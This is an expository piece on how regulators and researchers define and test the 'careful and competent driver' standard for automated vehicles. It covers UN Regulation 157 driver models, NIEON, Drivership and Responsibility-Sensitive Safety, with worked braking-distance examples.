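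Many engineers consider the trolley problem a poor source of requirements. It assumes certainty about who will die on each track, whereas a car has only probabilities, and the commission conceded that no existing technology could reliably assess the consequences of an accident. Braking is also usually better than swerving to choose a victim, especially since hard steering uses some of the tire grip the car needs to brake. Engineers therefore save more lives by working on earlier detection and lower speeds, as rule 5 requires.

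The possible cases are also endless. The commission had doubts even about its own rule that property damage is preferable to injury, since hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill and other damage could cut off a city's electricity. It kept the rule because the rule was feasible and would reduce harm in most cases. But it concluded that nobody can standardize choices between lives or program them in an ethically unquestionable way.

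The engineers are right that a list of dilemmas with approved answers would make a bad specification. It would also encourage companies to build cars that classify people by age or sex, which they would otherwise have little reason to do. But the ban on weighting is also a requirement about trolley cases, and engineers can use it because it excludes certain reasons for a choice without specifying the choice. The close calls in a paired test are trolley problems too. They can be unlikely on the road and still be useful, because the test uses them to check whether a personal trait changes the software's choice.

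### Whether animals are road users

All three texts protect people. The commission put preventing injury to people first, but held that protecting highly developed animals should take priority over simple property damage because animals can suffer. Rule 7 itself leaves out this middle rank and groups "animals or property" together.

A definition of risk can settle the same question less visibly. Nolte and colleagues point out that neither the EU regulation nor the UN's earlier rules for level 3 systems define risk itself. Both define unreasonable risk by comparison with a careful human driver, but only for occupants and "other road users". A dog's death therefore counts only if a dog is a road user. If it isn't, a car could run over more dogs than human drivers do without increasing the risk its manufacturer has to report, unless the collisions also endangered people. Koopman and Widen's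 broader concept of loss, which Nolte and colleagues discuss, explicitly includes the injury and death of animals.

In May 2026 the nonprofit Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user" in the UN's new regulation on automated driving. According to the meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the experts noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, since an annex describes animal behavior in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behavior. Some called the definition critical and asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further in Brussels in July but sent the regulation to its June vote in the meantime.

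A narrower definition could meet the objection about insects. The German commission's phrase "highly developed animals" is one attempt, but an engineer would need something more precise, such as a list of species or a minimum size. The point about the annex doesn't answer the proposal, because a car can detect a deer and brake for it solely to protect its passengers. The definition determines whether the deer's own injury also matters.

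The outcome of the July discussion is unclear. The session summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists many accepted changes to the guidance that accompanies the regulation, but does not mention animals or the definition. Two smaller proposals for that guidance were also before the session. One, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would name animals and children as examples of safety-relevant objects, on the grounds that neither can be expected to respond predictably to signals or traffic rules. The other, published there under the same title, would add animals to the example situations that test scenarios should cover.

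Even if the UN adopts both, they will do less than the change Sentient Futures asked for because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the guidance introduces no new obligations. An example in the guidance might lead a manufacturer to test whether its car stops for a dog, but the manufacturer could still exclude dogs when adding up the harm its cars cause.

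## The careful and competent driver in British and UN rules

The ban on weighing people by personal traits applies to emergencies that most cars will never encounter. The rest of the time, people expect a driver to take reasonable care. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of "a competent and careful driver", and dangerously if it falls far below. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same phrase to software, with the adjectives reversed. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the phrase for much of the world.

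A court applies the phrase "careful and competent" to one piece of driving after the event, so it doesn't need a general definition. Some respondents quoted in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to a call for evidence, noted that case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving. A regulator, however, has to decide in advance what the phrase requires of all the driving a fleet will ever do.

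### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered three standards in a joint report of January 2022. An automated vehicle could be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

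Each standard requires different evidence. The first requires somebody to judge how the car drives, the second requires a finding of fault for every crash, and the third requires only crash statistics. The third is also the easiest to meet, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

Everyone the commissions consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the standard, and some thought all three too low. The commissions left the choice to ministers. According to the Department for Transport's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026), which has the same title as the summary, the previous government then proposed the first of the three standards. Of the respondents, 56% supported it and 39% opposed it, and many asked what a careful and competent driver was.

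The 2024 Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The transport secretary must consider the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally", and must report every year on how well the whole fleet meets them.

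### The draft principles

The department published a draft on June 17, 2026 and took comments until September 9. It contains ten principles, under which self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to the road and the weather
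5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate

The last principle also limits which human drivers a developer may use for comparison. The comparison data must come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect, and the department expects the wider regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

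### Why the draft describes behavior

Most of the draft describes how a car should drive rather than how many people it may injure. The department chose this approach partly because it matches how people talk about good driving. Respondents who were asked what characterizes a careful and competent driver mentioned smooth braking, anticipating hazards and understanding hand signals. The department also commissioned six public workshops in three locations for its *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), and participants gave similar answers. Their support for the standard was moderate. It was stronger when they understood that the standard was higher than that of an average driver, but they often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

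The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer. The whole draft depends on this inference. The inference works fairly well for people, because those who have some driving skills tend to have the others. Someone who handles junctions and cyclists well for an hour will almost certainly recognize a horse, but software that handles them equally well can fail to. One concern in the call for evidence was that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations.

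Some respondents wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this because British trials will be too small to yield statistically significant results, local collision records are unreliable, and crash figures arrive too late to inform authorization decisions. The objection about size is strong. Suppose human drivers kill or seriously injure somebody once every 10 million miles. By the Poisson reasoning in ISO 21448, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A pilot of 50 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take twelve years to cover that distance.

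A larger fleet can produce such evidence, and the consultation cites some. Waymo found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. The department uses this to suggest that current vehicles outperform the average driver, but cautions that the figures come from a single company abroad. The annual assessment will also have to compare outcomes, because both aims in the Act concern them, but the draft sets no threshold for failure.

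### Why the standard is not higher

The Act would have allowed a standard above "careful and competent". Several respondents wanted one because they thought the proposed standard implied accepting the current number of deaths and ignored the advantages of machines that do not tire. They also expected the public to be less forgiving of machines than of people. The consultation cites a survey by the urban innovation company DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

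The department replies that careful and competent drivers are already safer than average ones, and that a stricter standard would delay the safety benefits of automated vehicles. It also wants to match the UN rules. These are substantial reasons, although the argument about delay holds only if the vehicles a stricter standard would hold back are safer than the drivers they would replace. The department also objects that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. This reason is weaker, because the department concedes that the call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either.

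The department also left out explainability, the ability to give reasons for what a vehicle did. In the call for evidence, 61% of those who answered supported leaving out a group of three possible principles that included explainability, and 26% objected. Some objectors argued that people need to know why a vehicle acted as it did to trust it, and that ethical oversight of safety decisions would suffer without explanations. The department considers explainability and cyber resilience "best dealt with elsewhere". The consultation names the document that sets out its approach to cyber security but names none for explainability.

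### What would show compliance?

The third principle asks vehicles to respond to hazards "proactively". On the street with parked cars, a dummy that steps out tests only whether the car reacts. To test prediction, an inspector needs runs in which nobody steps out, comparing the car's speed along an empty curb, along a row of parked cars, and along the same row with a child's feet visible beneath a van. A car that drove at the same speed each time would not be anticipating anything. This comparison is easy to make, but it doesn't show whether the car slows down enough.

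To decide what is enough, the inspector could ask how fast a careful human would drive, but a car can be equivalent to that human in its behavior or in the result. Some respondents cited 1.6 seconds as the reaction time that courts consider reasonable for a human driver. With braking of 7 m/s², a driver with that reaction time can stop within 10 m from about 18 km/h, while software that reacts in half a second can do so from 32 km/h. The car should therefore pass the parked cars at 18 km/h if it has to match the human's behavior, but if it only has to match the result, it may drive at 32 km/h and use its faster reactions to save time.

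Even then, the results match only for a child who appears 10 m ahead. If the child steps out 5 m ahead, the human driver hits the child at 18 km/h, while the car hits the child at about 30 km/h. The draft's focus on behavior favors the lower speed, but the Act's phrase "a level of safety equivalent to" fits either reading.

The sixth principle, improving safety "for all", is harder to test because its wording is inconsistent. The consultation says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but the text under the principle says only that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This would permit a proportionate increase, and the draft doesn't specify what the increase should be proportionate to. The looser wording is weaker than expected, since 85% of those who answered had supported a principle on equality and fairness.

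Before release, an inspector could measure how far away the car detects different people, such as a wheelchair user and someone walking. Respondents complained that developers do not test with dummies of varied appearance and movement. None of the 80 responses came from a disability group, according to the department's breakdown.

After release, the department could compare injuries by group, but a small group would have few injuries to compare. Suppose human drivers would have injured 40 pedestrians on foot and 2 wheelchair users in one year on the streets where a fleet operates, and the fleet injures 20 and 4. Total injuries have fallen from 42 to 24, but injuries to wheelchair users have doubled. Yet a fleet exactly as safe for wheelchair users as human drivers would still injure four or more of them in about one year out of seven by chance, so one year's figures could not show whether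 the fleet was more dangerous for them. Near misses are more frequent and would reveal a pattern sooner, but several industry respondents opposed reporting them, saying it would be neither useful nor practical.

### Borrowing the driving examiner's standard

Regulators in Britain and the Netherlands have tried to compensate for the missing definition by turning to people whose job is to assess drivers. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs British driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its driving examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The agencies intend to use the resulting list of competencies first for commercial pilot schemes, and the department expects it to support full authorization later.

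The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane. These systems already had to drive like a competent and careful human. In TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024), Esra van Dam, a scientist at the Dutch research organization, asked what that meant and how to measure it. RDW defines such a driver as one skilled enough to enter the examiner training program of CBR, the Dutch driving test organization. Assessors compare the system's driving with categories taken from human driving standards.

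This sets a demanding standard for ordinary driving that the public may accept. At the British workshops, one participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. Examiners can also notice faults that nobody thought to list, such as edging forward at a crossing and making pedestrians hesitate.

But a drive with an examiner is a small sample. DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes a test for prospective examiners that lasts about 45 minutes, covers various types of road and includes one reversing maneuver. A car that crashed once every 100 hours would be far more dangerous than almost any human driver, yet it would complete more than 99% of 45-minute drives without a crash. An examiner's verdict on software therefore needs support from simulation and much longer road tests, which the department also plans to use.

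Applicants must also talk for about five minutes while driving, describing what they observe, how they prioritize risks and what they plan to do. This lets the assessor distinguish a driver who slowed down because of a hidden driveway from one who slowed down by chance. The software equivalent would be some form of explainability. Without it, the assessor can judge what the car did but has much less evidence of what it will do on a different street.

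### The UN rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted two regulations on automated driving systems on June 24, 2026. It needed two because countries check vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries such as those in the European Union, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) list as No. 26 in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. It also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

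Neither regulation took effect immediately. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. But under a formal notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026), Regulation No. 185 becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The global technical regulation depends on each country writing it into its own law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not do so, although the text may still influence American regulators.

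The central requirement is that the system be free from unreasonable risk and perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". More specifically, the draft that Sidley describes requires that the system's driving not cause a collision and that the system aim to reduce the severity of any it cannot avoid, but it sets no quantitative performance requirements.

The UN rules require the manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, present a safety case and report on how its vehicles perform on the road. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Authorities may still demand demonstrations or further tests. This flexibility lets one text cover both a campus shuttle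 and a motorway truck, and makes it harder for a company to tune its software to a known list of tests. It also leaves more of the standard for others to fill in. China's representative told the drafters that her country was basing its national rules on the draft but adding more detailed provisions.

In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which the manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept of a competent and careful driver. A revised version, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, calls the driver a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers may use a reference driver model, a list of behaviors, or both, and authorities should not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore win approval for the same streets by comparing their cars with different versions of this driver. The authority can reject a poor choice, but it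 has to dispute the company's argument because the regulation doesn't give a figure it can cite.

### Can anyone measure it?

The nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) raised this problem in comments to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It accepts the human driver as a general concept but considers the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. Manufacturers would need such criteria to certify their vehicles, and NHTSA would need them to check compliance when questions arise. In Consumer Reports' own survey of 2,130 American adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for traditional ones, and 79% supported a "vision test" to show that a vehicle detects people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test could replace part of the phrase with something measurable.

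The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association in the United States, made the same criticism on the same day. It wrote that the standard "lacks objective measurement criteria" and that nobody can currently quantify it. The Alliance still supported adopting the regulation, but wanted researchers and industry to develop performance measures for particular scenarios. The British technology association techUK doubts that a general measure is possible, because careful driving may mean different things in different countries and operating conditions, and no single metric will suit every vehicle.

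The alliance also objected to the rule that a system must not cause collisions, which it called unachievable, and proposed a test of unreasonable risk instead. That test would not solve the measurement problem, because what counts as unreasonable depends on what society accepts.

The lack of a measure of careful driving matters more in the United States than in Europe. A European authority can exercise judgment before a vehicle goes on sale, as an examiner does. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, because a company cannot certify that it has met a standard nobody can measure. Consumer Reports therefore wants independent experts or NHTSA to assess safety cases, so that they do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". The alliance is skeptical, arguing that judgments about a company's internal processes remain subjective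 even when outsiders review them. But without a measurable standard or an outside reviewer, the company alone would decide before release whether its software drives like a careful person.

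## Testing software against a model of a careful driver

The main attempt to measure careful driving is the reference driver model, a mathematical description of how a good human driver would react to danger. Engineers run the model and the software separately through the same simulated situation. If the model avoids a crash, the software has to avoid it too.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of driver models, interprets "careful" in the legal phrase "careful and competent" as noticing a risk in time, and "competent" as driving skill, which shows mainly in critical situations. It also warns that an overly careful driver would make a poor benchmark, because software built to match one would hold up traffic.

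### Two model drivers in one regulation

The best-known models are in an annex to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping systems. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes the regulation as the first global one for approving an automated driving system. The annex deals with three situations. In a cut-in, another car suddenly moves into the lane just ahead. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane, which may reveal a stationary vehicle. In the third, the car ahead brakes suddenly.

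A crash in one of these situations counts as preventable if a simulated competent and careful driver would have avoided it. The software must avoid preventable crashes. Manufacturers and authorities can use two models as guidance when deciding which crashes are preventable.

The careful and competent driver model (CCDM), from the Japanese carmakers' association, uses fixed thresholds. In a cut-in, the modeled driver ignores the other car while it stays within 0.375 m of the center of its own lane, since drivers normally wander that much. Once the car leaves this zone, the modeled driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The modeled driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing) is below 2 s.

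For cut-ins, the fuzzy safety model predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross, rather than using such a zone. It also calculates how much room the car behind would need if the one in front braked hard, using a safe-distance formula similar to that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It then scores the gap's risk from 0, if comfortable braking would be enough, to 1, if even maximum braking would not be. This grading is why the model is called "fuzzy". The higher the score, the harder the model brakes, up to 4 m/s². A second score, for imminent collisions, can raise the braking to 6 m/s².

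| | CCDM | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the reaction to a cut-in | The other car is more than 0.375 m from its lane center | Paths will cross and a risk score is above 0 |
| Perception time | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Maximum deceleration | 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) | 6 m/s² |
| Rate at which braking builds up | Full braking after 0.6 s | 12.65 m/s³, about the same rate |

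Both models can only brake, not steer. UNECE bases the CCDM's values on attentive drivers with driver assistance systems, so this "human" benchmark includes some technical help. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) points out that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the values, although the Japanese association has published some background.

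### One cut-in, opposite verdicts

Small changes to these values can reverse the verdict on the software. Suppose the software is driving at 60 km/h and a car ahead in the next lane is travelling at 30 km/h, so the gap closes at 8.3 m/s. The other car starts to move toward the software's lane at a steady 1 m/s, and it is 16 m ahead when it leaves the 0.375 m zone.

The gap the CCDM needs has three parts:

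- During the 1.15 s before it brakes, the model driver closes 9.6 m of the gap.
- While the braking builds up, it closes another 4.5 m, and the speed difference falls to 6.1 m/s.
- At full braking, it closes 6.1² / (2 × 7.6) = 2.4 m before it is down to the other car's speed.

The total is 16.5 m, half a meter more than the model driver has, so it hits the other car at a speed difference of about 10 km/h. The crash therefore counts as unpreventable, and the software does not fail the benchmark if it crashes here too.

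If the model driver perceives the risk in 0.2 s instead of 0.4 s, it needs only 14.9 m and stops closing the gap with 1.1 m to spare. The crash is now preventable, so software that crashes in the same way fails the test.

The crash is also preventable under the fuzzy safety model, without any change to the model's values. When the other car begins to move sideways, it is 19 m ahead and there is 1.7 m between the sides of the two cars. It will be in the path of the software's car in 1.7 s, long before that car could pass it. By the model's formulas, a gap is safe above 44 m and unsafe below 31 m, after subtracting a 2 m margin, so the risk score is 1. The model starts braking 0.75 s after the first sideways movement, about 0.8 s earlier than the CCDM. Even when braking at 4 m/s², it avoids the other car by almost 3 m.

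The annex does not specify which model takes precedence when their results differ, so a company whose software did not avoid a collision in this cut-in could cite the CCDM in its defense, while a critic could cite the fuzzy safety model.

Software can also meet the standard set by either model without using its own strengths, such as faster reactions. Software that reacted to the same cue in half a second and braked as hard as the CCDM would need a gap of only 11 m. UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that count as unpreventable under the models, but the benchmark does not require them to.

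### Comparing the models with people

Olleja and colleagues tested whether the two models behave like the people they represent. They found no earlier study that had tested either model on real emergencies.

The researchers took their data from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving for up to three years. They used 38 near-crashes in which a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked in time, excluding cases where that driver's distraction had contributed to the danger. They reconstructed both cars' movements from video, removed the driver's braking so that the car kept its speed, and had each model control the car instead. With no braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

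| Compared with the human driver | CCDM | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later without crashing | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. People respond faster when a situation is more urgent, but the CCDM uses the same 1.15 s delay for a swerve as for a slow drift. The human driver began braking while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of the cases, compared with 35% for the CCDM.

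The fuzzy safety model had the opposite problem. In five cases it braked more than 2 s before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. An earlier study that ran it on ordinary highway traffic found that it often braked for cars that never left their own lane.

The sample favors the human drivers, because a near-crash is by definition a crash the driver avoided. Even a faithful model of a careful driver might have crashed in one or two of these cases, so Olleja and colleagues want future tests to include real crashes. But nobody picked these drivers for their skill, and two thirds of them were under 35, so a model that usually brakes later than they did is hard to defend as careful and competent.

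The evidence against the fuzzy safety model is weaker. A careful driver might well brake earlier than people who ended up in a near-crash, so a difference of 0.7 s is not necessarily a fault. Braking for a car two lanes away is harder to justify. Software built to match that behavior could annoy its passengers and surprise the driver behind.

*Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) adds that the regulation doesn't explain what it means to take "guidance" from the models, so companies may treat outperforming a model as proof that their software is good enough. One possible fix is to make the model respond to the other car's sideways speed as well as its position. Olleja and other researchers used both to identify the start of a lane change in a study of 1,073 lane changes in Gothenburg.

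### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo researchers have developed a different model, NIEON (non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), which represents a sober, alert driver who is already looking at the danger.

In NIEON, unlike in the UN models, surprise starts the driver's reaction. The model driver has expectations about what will happen next, based on the situation and past experience, and does not react while the other car behaves as expected. When the car does something unexpected, the driver is surprised and starts to revise their beliefs, which leads to the response.

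When the reaction time starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. In the cut-in above, the CCDM needed a gap of 16.5 m and had 16 m. If the same 1.15 s reaction time had started at the first sideways movement, when the gap was still 19 m, the CCDM would have avoided the crash.

The researchers set NIEON's response timing by fitting the model to recordings of everyday driving, using only drivers who were unimpaired and had their eyes on the conflict. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a 2022 study that showed how to use the model as a benchmark in simulated tests of collision avoidance. In such comparisons, engineers put the model and the software in the same conflict and compare the outcomes, typically the risk of a crash or an injury. The software may brake earlier or later than the model, or steer instead, as long as the result is at least as good.

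Olleja considers NIEON particularly promising for deciding when the reaction should begin, but objects that it captures only surprise, not urgency. A car two lanes away that changes lanes without signaling may be surprising but leaves plenty of time to react. The modeled driver also always watches the conflict, whereas even the most attentive real driver has to look around and can miss a car approaching from the side or from behind, so in this respect NIEON is stricter than a real careful driver. A company developed NIEON to judge its own product, which the proposed UN guidance on the careful and competent driver would allow as long as the company explained its choice.

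NIEON covers only how a driver responds to a conflict, but a good driver also avoids causing one. Waymo researchers have a separate model for this, which measures how much a maneuver would surprise other road users by comparing what they would have predicted with what the car did. Software that braked for every car drifting in the next lane, as the fuzzy safety model does, would probably score badly.

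### Learning the benchmark from traffic

Experts wrote the UN models by hand, for a few situations. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and Shum, 2026) argues that existing models handle interactions between at most three road users and neglect comfort, travel time and energy use. It proposes replacing them with a benchmark based on a "driver foundation model", a large AI model trained on recordings of human driving.

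The recordings come from drones hovering over roads. By January 2026, Zhang and colleagues had collected more than 7.5 million trajectories from places such as intersections, roundabouts, parking lots and icy roads. A developer would describe a situation in words, and the model would return a reference path and the range of human behavior. The developer could then check, for example, whether the car's braking fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of human drivers. The model would also identify what made people slow down, such as a pedestrian's posture.

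Zhang and colleagues' proposal is a position paper and does not include a trained model. If it worked, it could be used to estimate things that the UN models cannot, such as how fast people drive past parked cars in snow. But drone recordings contain few emergencies. Olleja found very little hard braking in a drone dataset of 110,000 vehicles on German highways, and the crashes Olleja simulated from this data were milder than real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating rare situations artificially, but someone would still have to show that the drivers in them behave like real people.

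Drone recordings also don't show whether a driver is drunk or looking at a phone. Developers could not easily filter the recordings as NIEON's creators did, so the benchmark would include the drivers whom the careful and competent standard is supposed to exclude. A percentile measures only how common a behavior is. If nearly everyone drives too close to the car in front, software that does the same will be well inside the normal range.

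### What drivers do and what they ought to do

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues address this last problem with a distinction from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what people will do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what they ought to do. People reasonably expect some drivers to be drunk, since 30% of the drivers killed on American roads in 2022 had more than 0.08% alcohol in their blood. They also believe nobody ought to drive drunk.

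The paper calls good driving "Drivership" and defines it as meeting the normative expectations that a society shares, as far as is feasible. For example, an average car needs about 40 m to stop from 60 mph, so nobody can reasonably expect it to stop in 23 m. Drivership also includes social behavior, such as not cutting people off, even when there is no clear risk of injury.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also describe "furtherance" expectations, which concern behavior that would improve traffic but that people do not yet demand. For example, people think both drivers should pull onto the shoulder after a minor collision on a freeway, but it may be safer to leave the freeway before stopping, so that nobody crashes into their cars.

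NIEON is only partly a model of normative expectations, although the paper presents it as one, in contrast to models of the general driving population. Limiting the data to sober, attentive drivers is a normative choice because it reflects a judgment about how drivers ought to be. But the response timing still comes from what those drivers did, and data on how quickly they braked can't establish whether that was quick enough. Any model fitted to behavior has this limit. Its developers can choose better drivers to copy, but they need a reason from outside the data to call those drivers better.

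A simulation that starts when a hazard appears tests a driver's competence but leaves out much of the care a driver takes beforehand. Suppose a car passes a row of parked cars at 50 km/h and a child steps out 10 m ahead. A model driver who needs 0.75 s to start braking covers 10.4 m in that time and hits the child at full speed. By the reasoning in Regulation No. 157, the crash is unpreventable, so software that also hits the child passes. A careful driver would have prevented the crash by slowing down before the child appeared, but the simulation takes the car's speed as given.

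Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe a similar case from 1899, when Henry Bliss became the first person to die in a car crash in the United States. He had stepped off a streetcar in New York into the path of a car that was driving close to the streetcar because of a parked truck. The driver may have had no time to react, but he arguably should have expected passengers to step out and slowed down before entering the narrow passage. They therefore suggest evaluating the whole chain of decisions that led to a conflict as well as each maneuver.

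In a safety case, Drivership would help to decide which risks are unreasonable. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues take the standards' phrase "valid societal moral concepts" to mean, for driving behavior, feasible normative expectations. A risk could then count as reasonable even if it led to a severe crash, as long as the software had driven properly. This gives a lot of influence to whoever determines what people expect. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues list many possible sources for these expectations, including traffic law, training materials for new drivers and interviews, and say that no single one is enough.

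A footnote also limits Drivership to norms that most people follow. A speed limit that most drivers ignore would therefore seem not to qualify, which brings back part of the problem the distinction was meant to solve.

Another way to get a number is to ask people to judge driving as they watch it. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a method in which expert assessors record their opinion of a human driver during a drive. Researchers express parts of the driving, such as the distance to the car in front, as formulas and look for the range of values that the experts accept. On the street with parked cars, the assessors could indicate the speed above which passing the cars is no longer acceptable. The limit would then come from a judgment about how people ought to drive, even if most drivers exceed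 it.

So far, the method has produced only a proof of concept for following distance on highways. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that researchers would have to scale it up considerably to cover the variety of traffic situations and Europe's different driving cultures. They also describe the question behind Regulation No. 157, which collisions a competent human driver can prevent, as an open research topic.

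## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a duty of care written as a formula

A driver model describes how people react to danger, so its developers still have to argue that reacting that way is good enough. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts instead from the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS as a mathematical interpretation of this duty in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver assistance and automated driving systems.

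"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a way to show safety without relying on mileage. The paper argues that society will accept automated cars only if they cause no more than about one death per billion hours of driving. A fleet would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles to demonstrate that, and start again after any change to the planning software. With a formal model, engineers could instead prove that the planning software never causes a crash. The model also had to match how people understand the duty of care and allow driving that does not block traffic.

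### Five rules

RSS formalizes five "common sense" rules:

1. *Do not hit someone from behind.* The car keeps enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes hard.
2. *Do not cut in recklessly.* The car also keeps a minimum sideways distance. This covers how far two vehicles could move toward each other before both stop moving sideways, plus a small margin because no car drives perfectly straight.
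3. *Right-of-way is given, not taken.* A car on the priority route may drive normally as long as the other vehicle can still stop before entering that route. But if somebody has run a red light and is blocking the junction, a car with a green light and enough room to brake must do so.
4. *Be careful of areas with limited visibility.* The car must assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user, moving at any speed up to a limit that counts as reasonable there.
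5. *Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.* When somebody else breaks the rules, the car predicts that they will carry on as before and looks for a way out that respects its duties to everyone else.

A situation is dangerous when two vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each vehicle's "proper response", the action it must then take, depends on which distance became too short last. Cars traveling side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts toward the other, it has to stop moving sideways. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so if the gap between them shrinks too far, the one behind has to brake. A driver who cuts in with too little room has therefore broken the rules, but if the driver leaves enough room, the driver behind becomes responsible for keeping the distance.

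### The following distance

The formula for the first rule compares two stopping distances in the worst case. The leader brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower does not react at first and may even be accelerating, and then brakes less hard than the leader. The follower is now the faster car, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. It must therefore be at least as long as the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's:

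d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a during the response time and then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, a is 3 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². By the end of the response time, the follower may have reached 16.5 m/s.

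| Part of the formula | If the follower brakes at 4 m/s² | If the follower brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the original speed during the response time | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Follower's braking distance from 16.5 m/s | 34.0 m | 22.7 m |
| Leader's braking distance (subtracted) | 14.1 m | 14.1 m |
| Minimum gap | 27.8 m | 16.5 m |

### How much caution the parameters demand

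The physics is the same in both columns. The 11.3 m difference comes from a decision about how hard the follower commits to brake. Committing to 6 m/s² lets it follow more closely, but means harder braking and more risk if the road turns out to be slippery. If the follower keeps a gap of 16.5 m and then manages only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stopped leader at 34 km/h.

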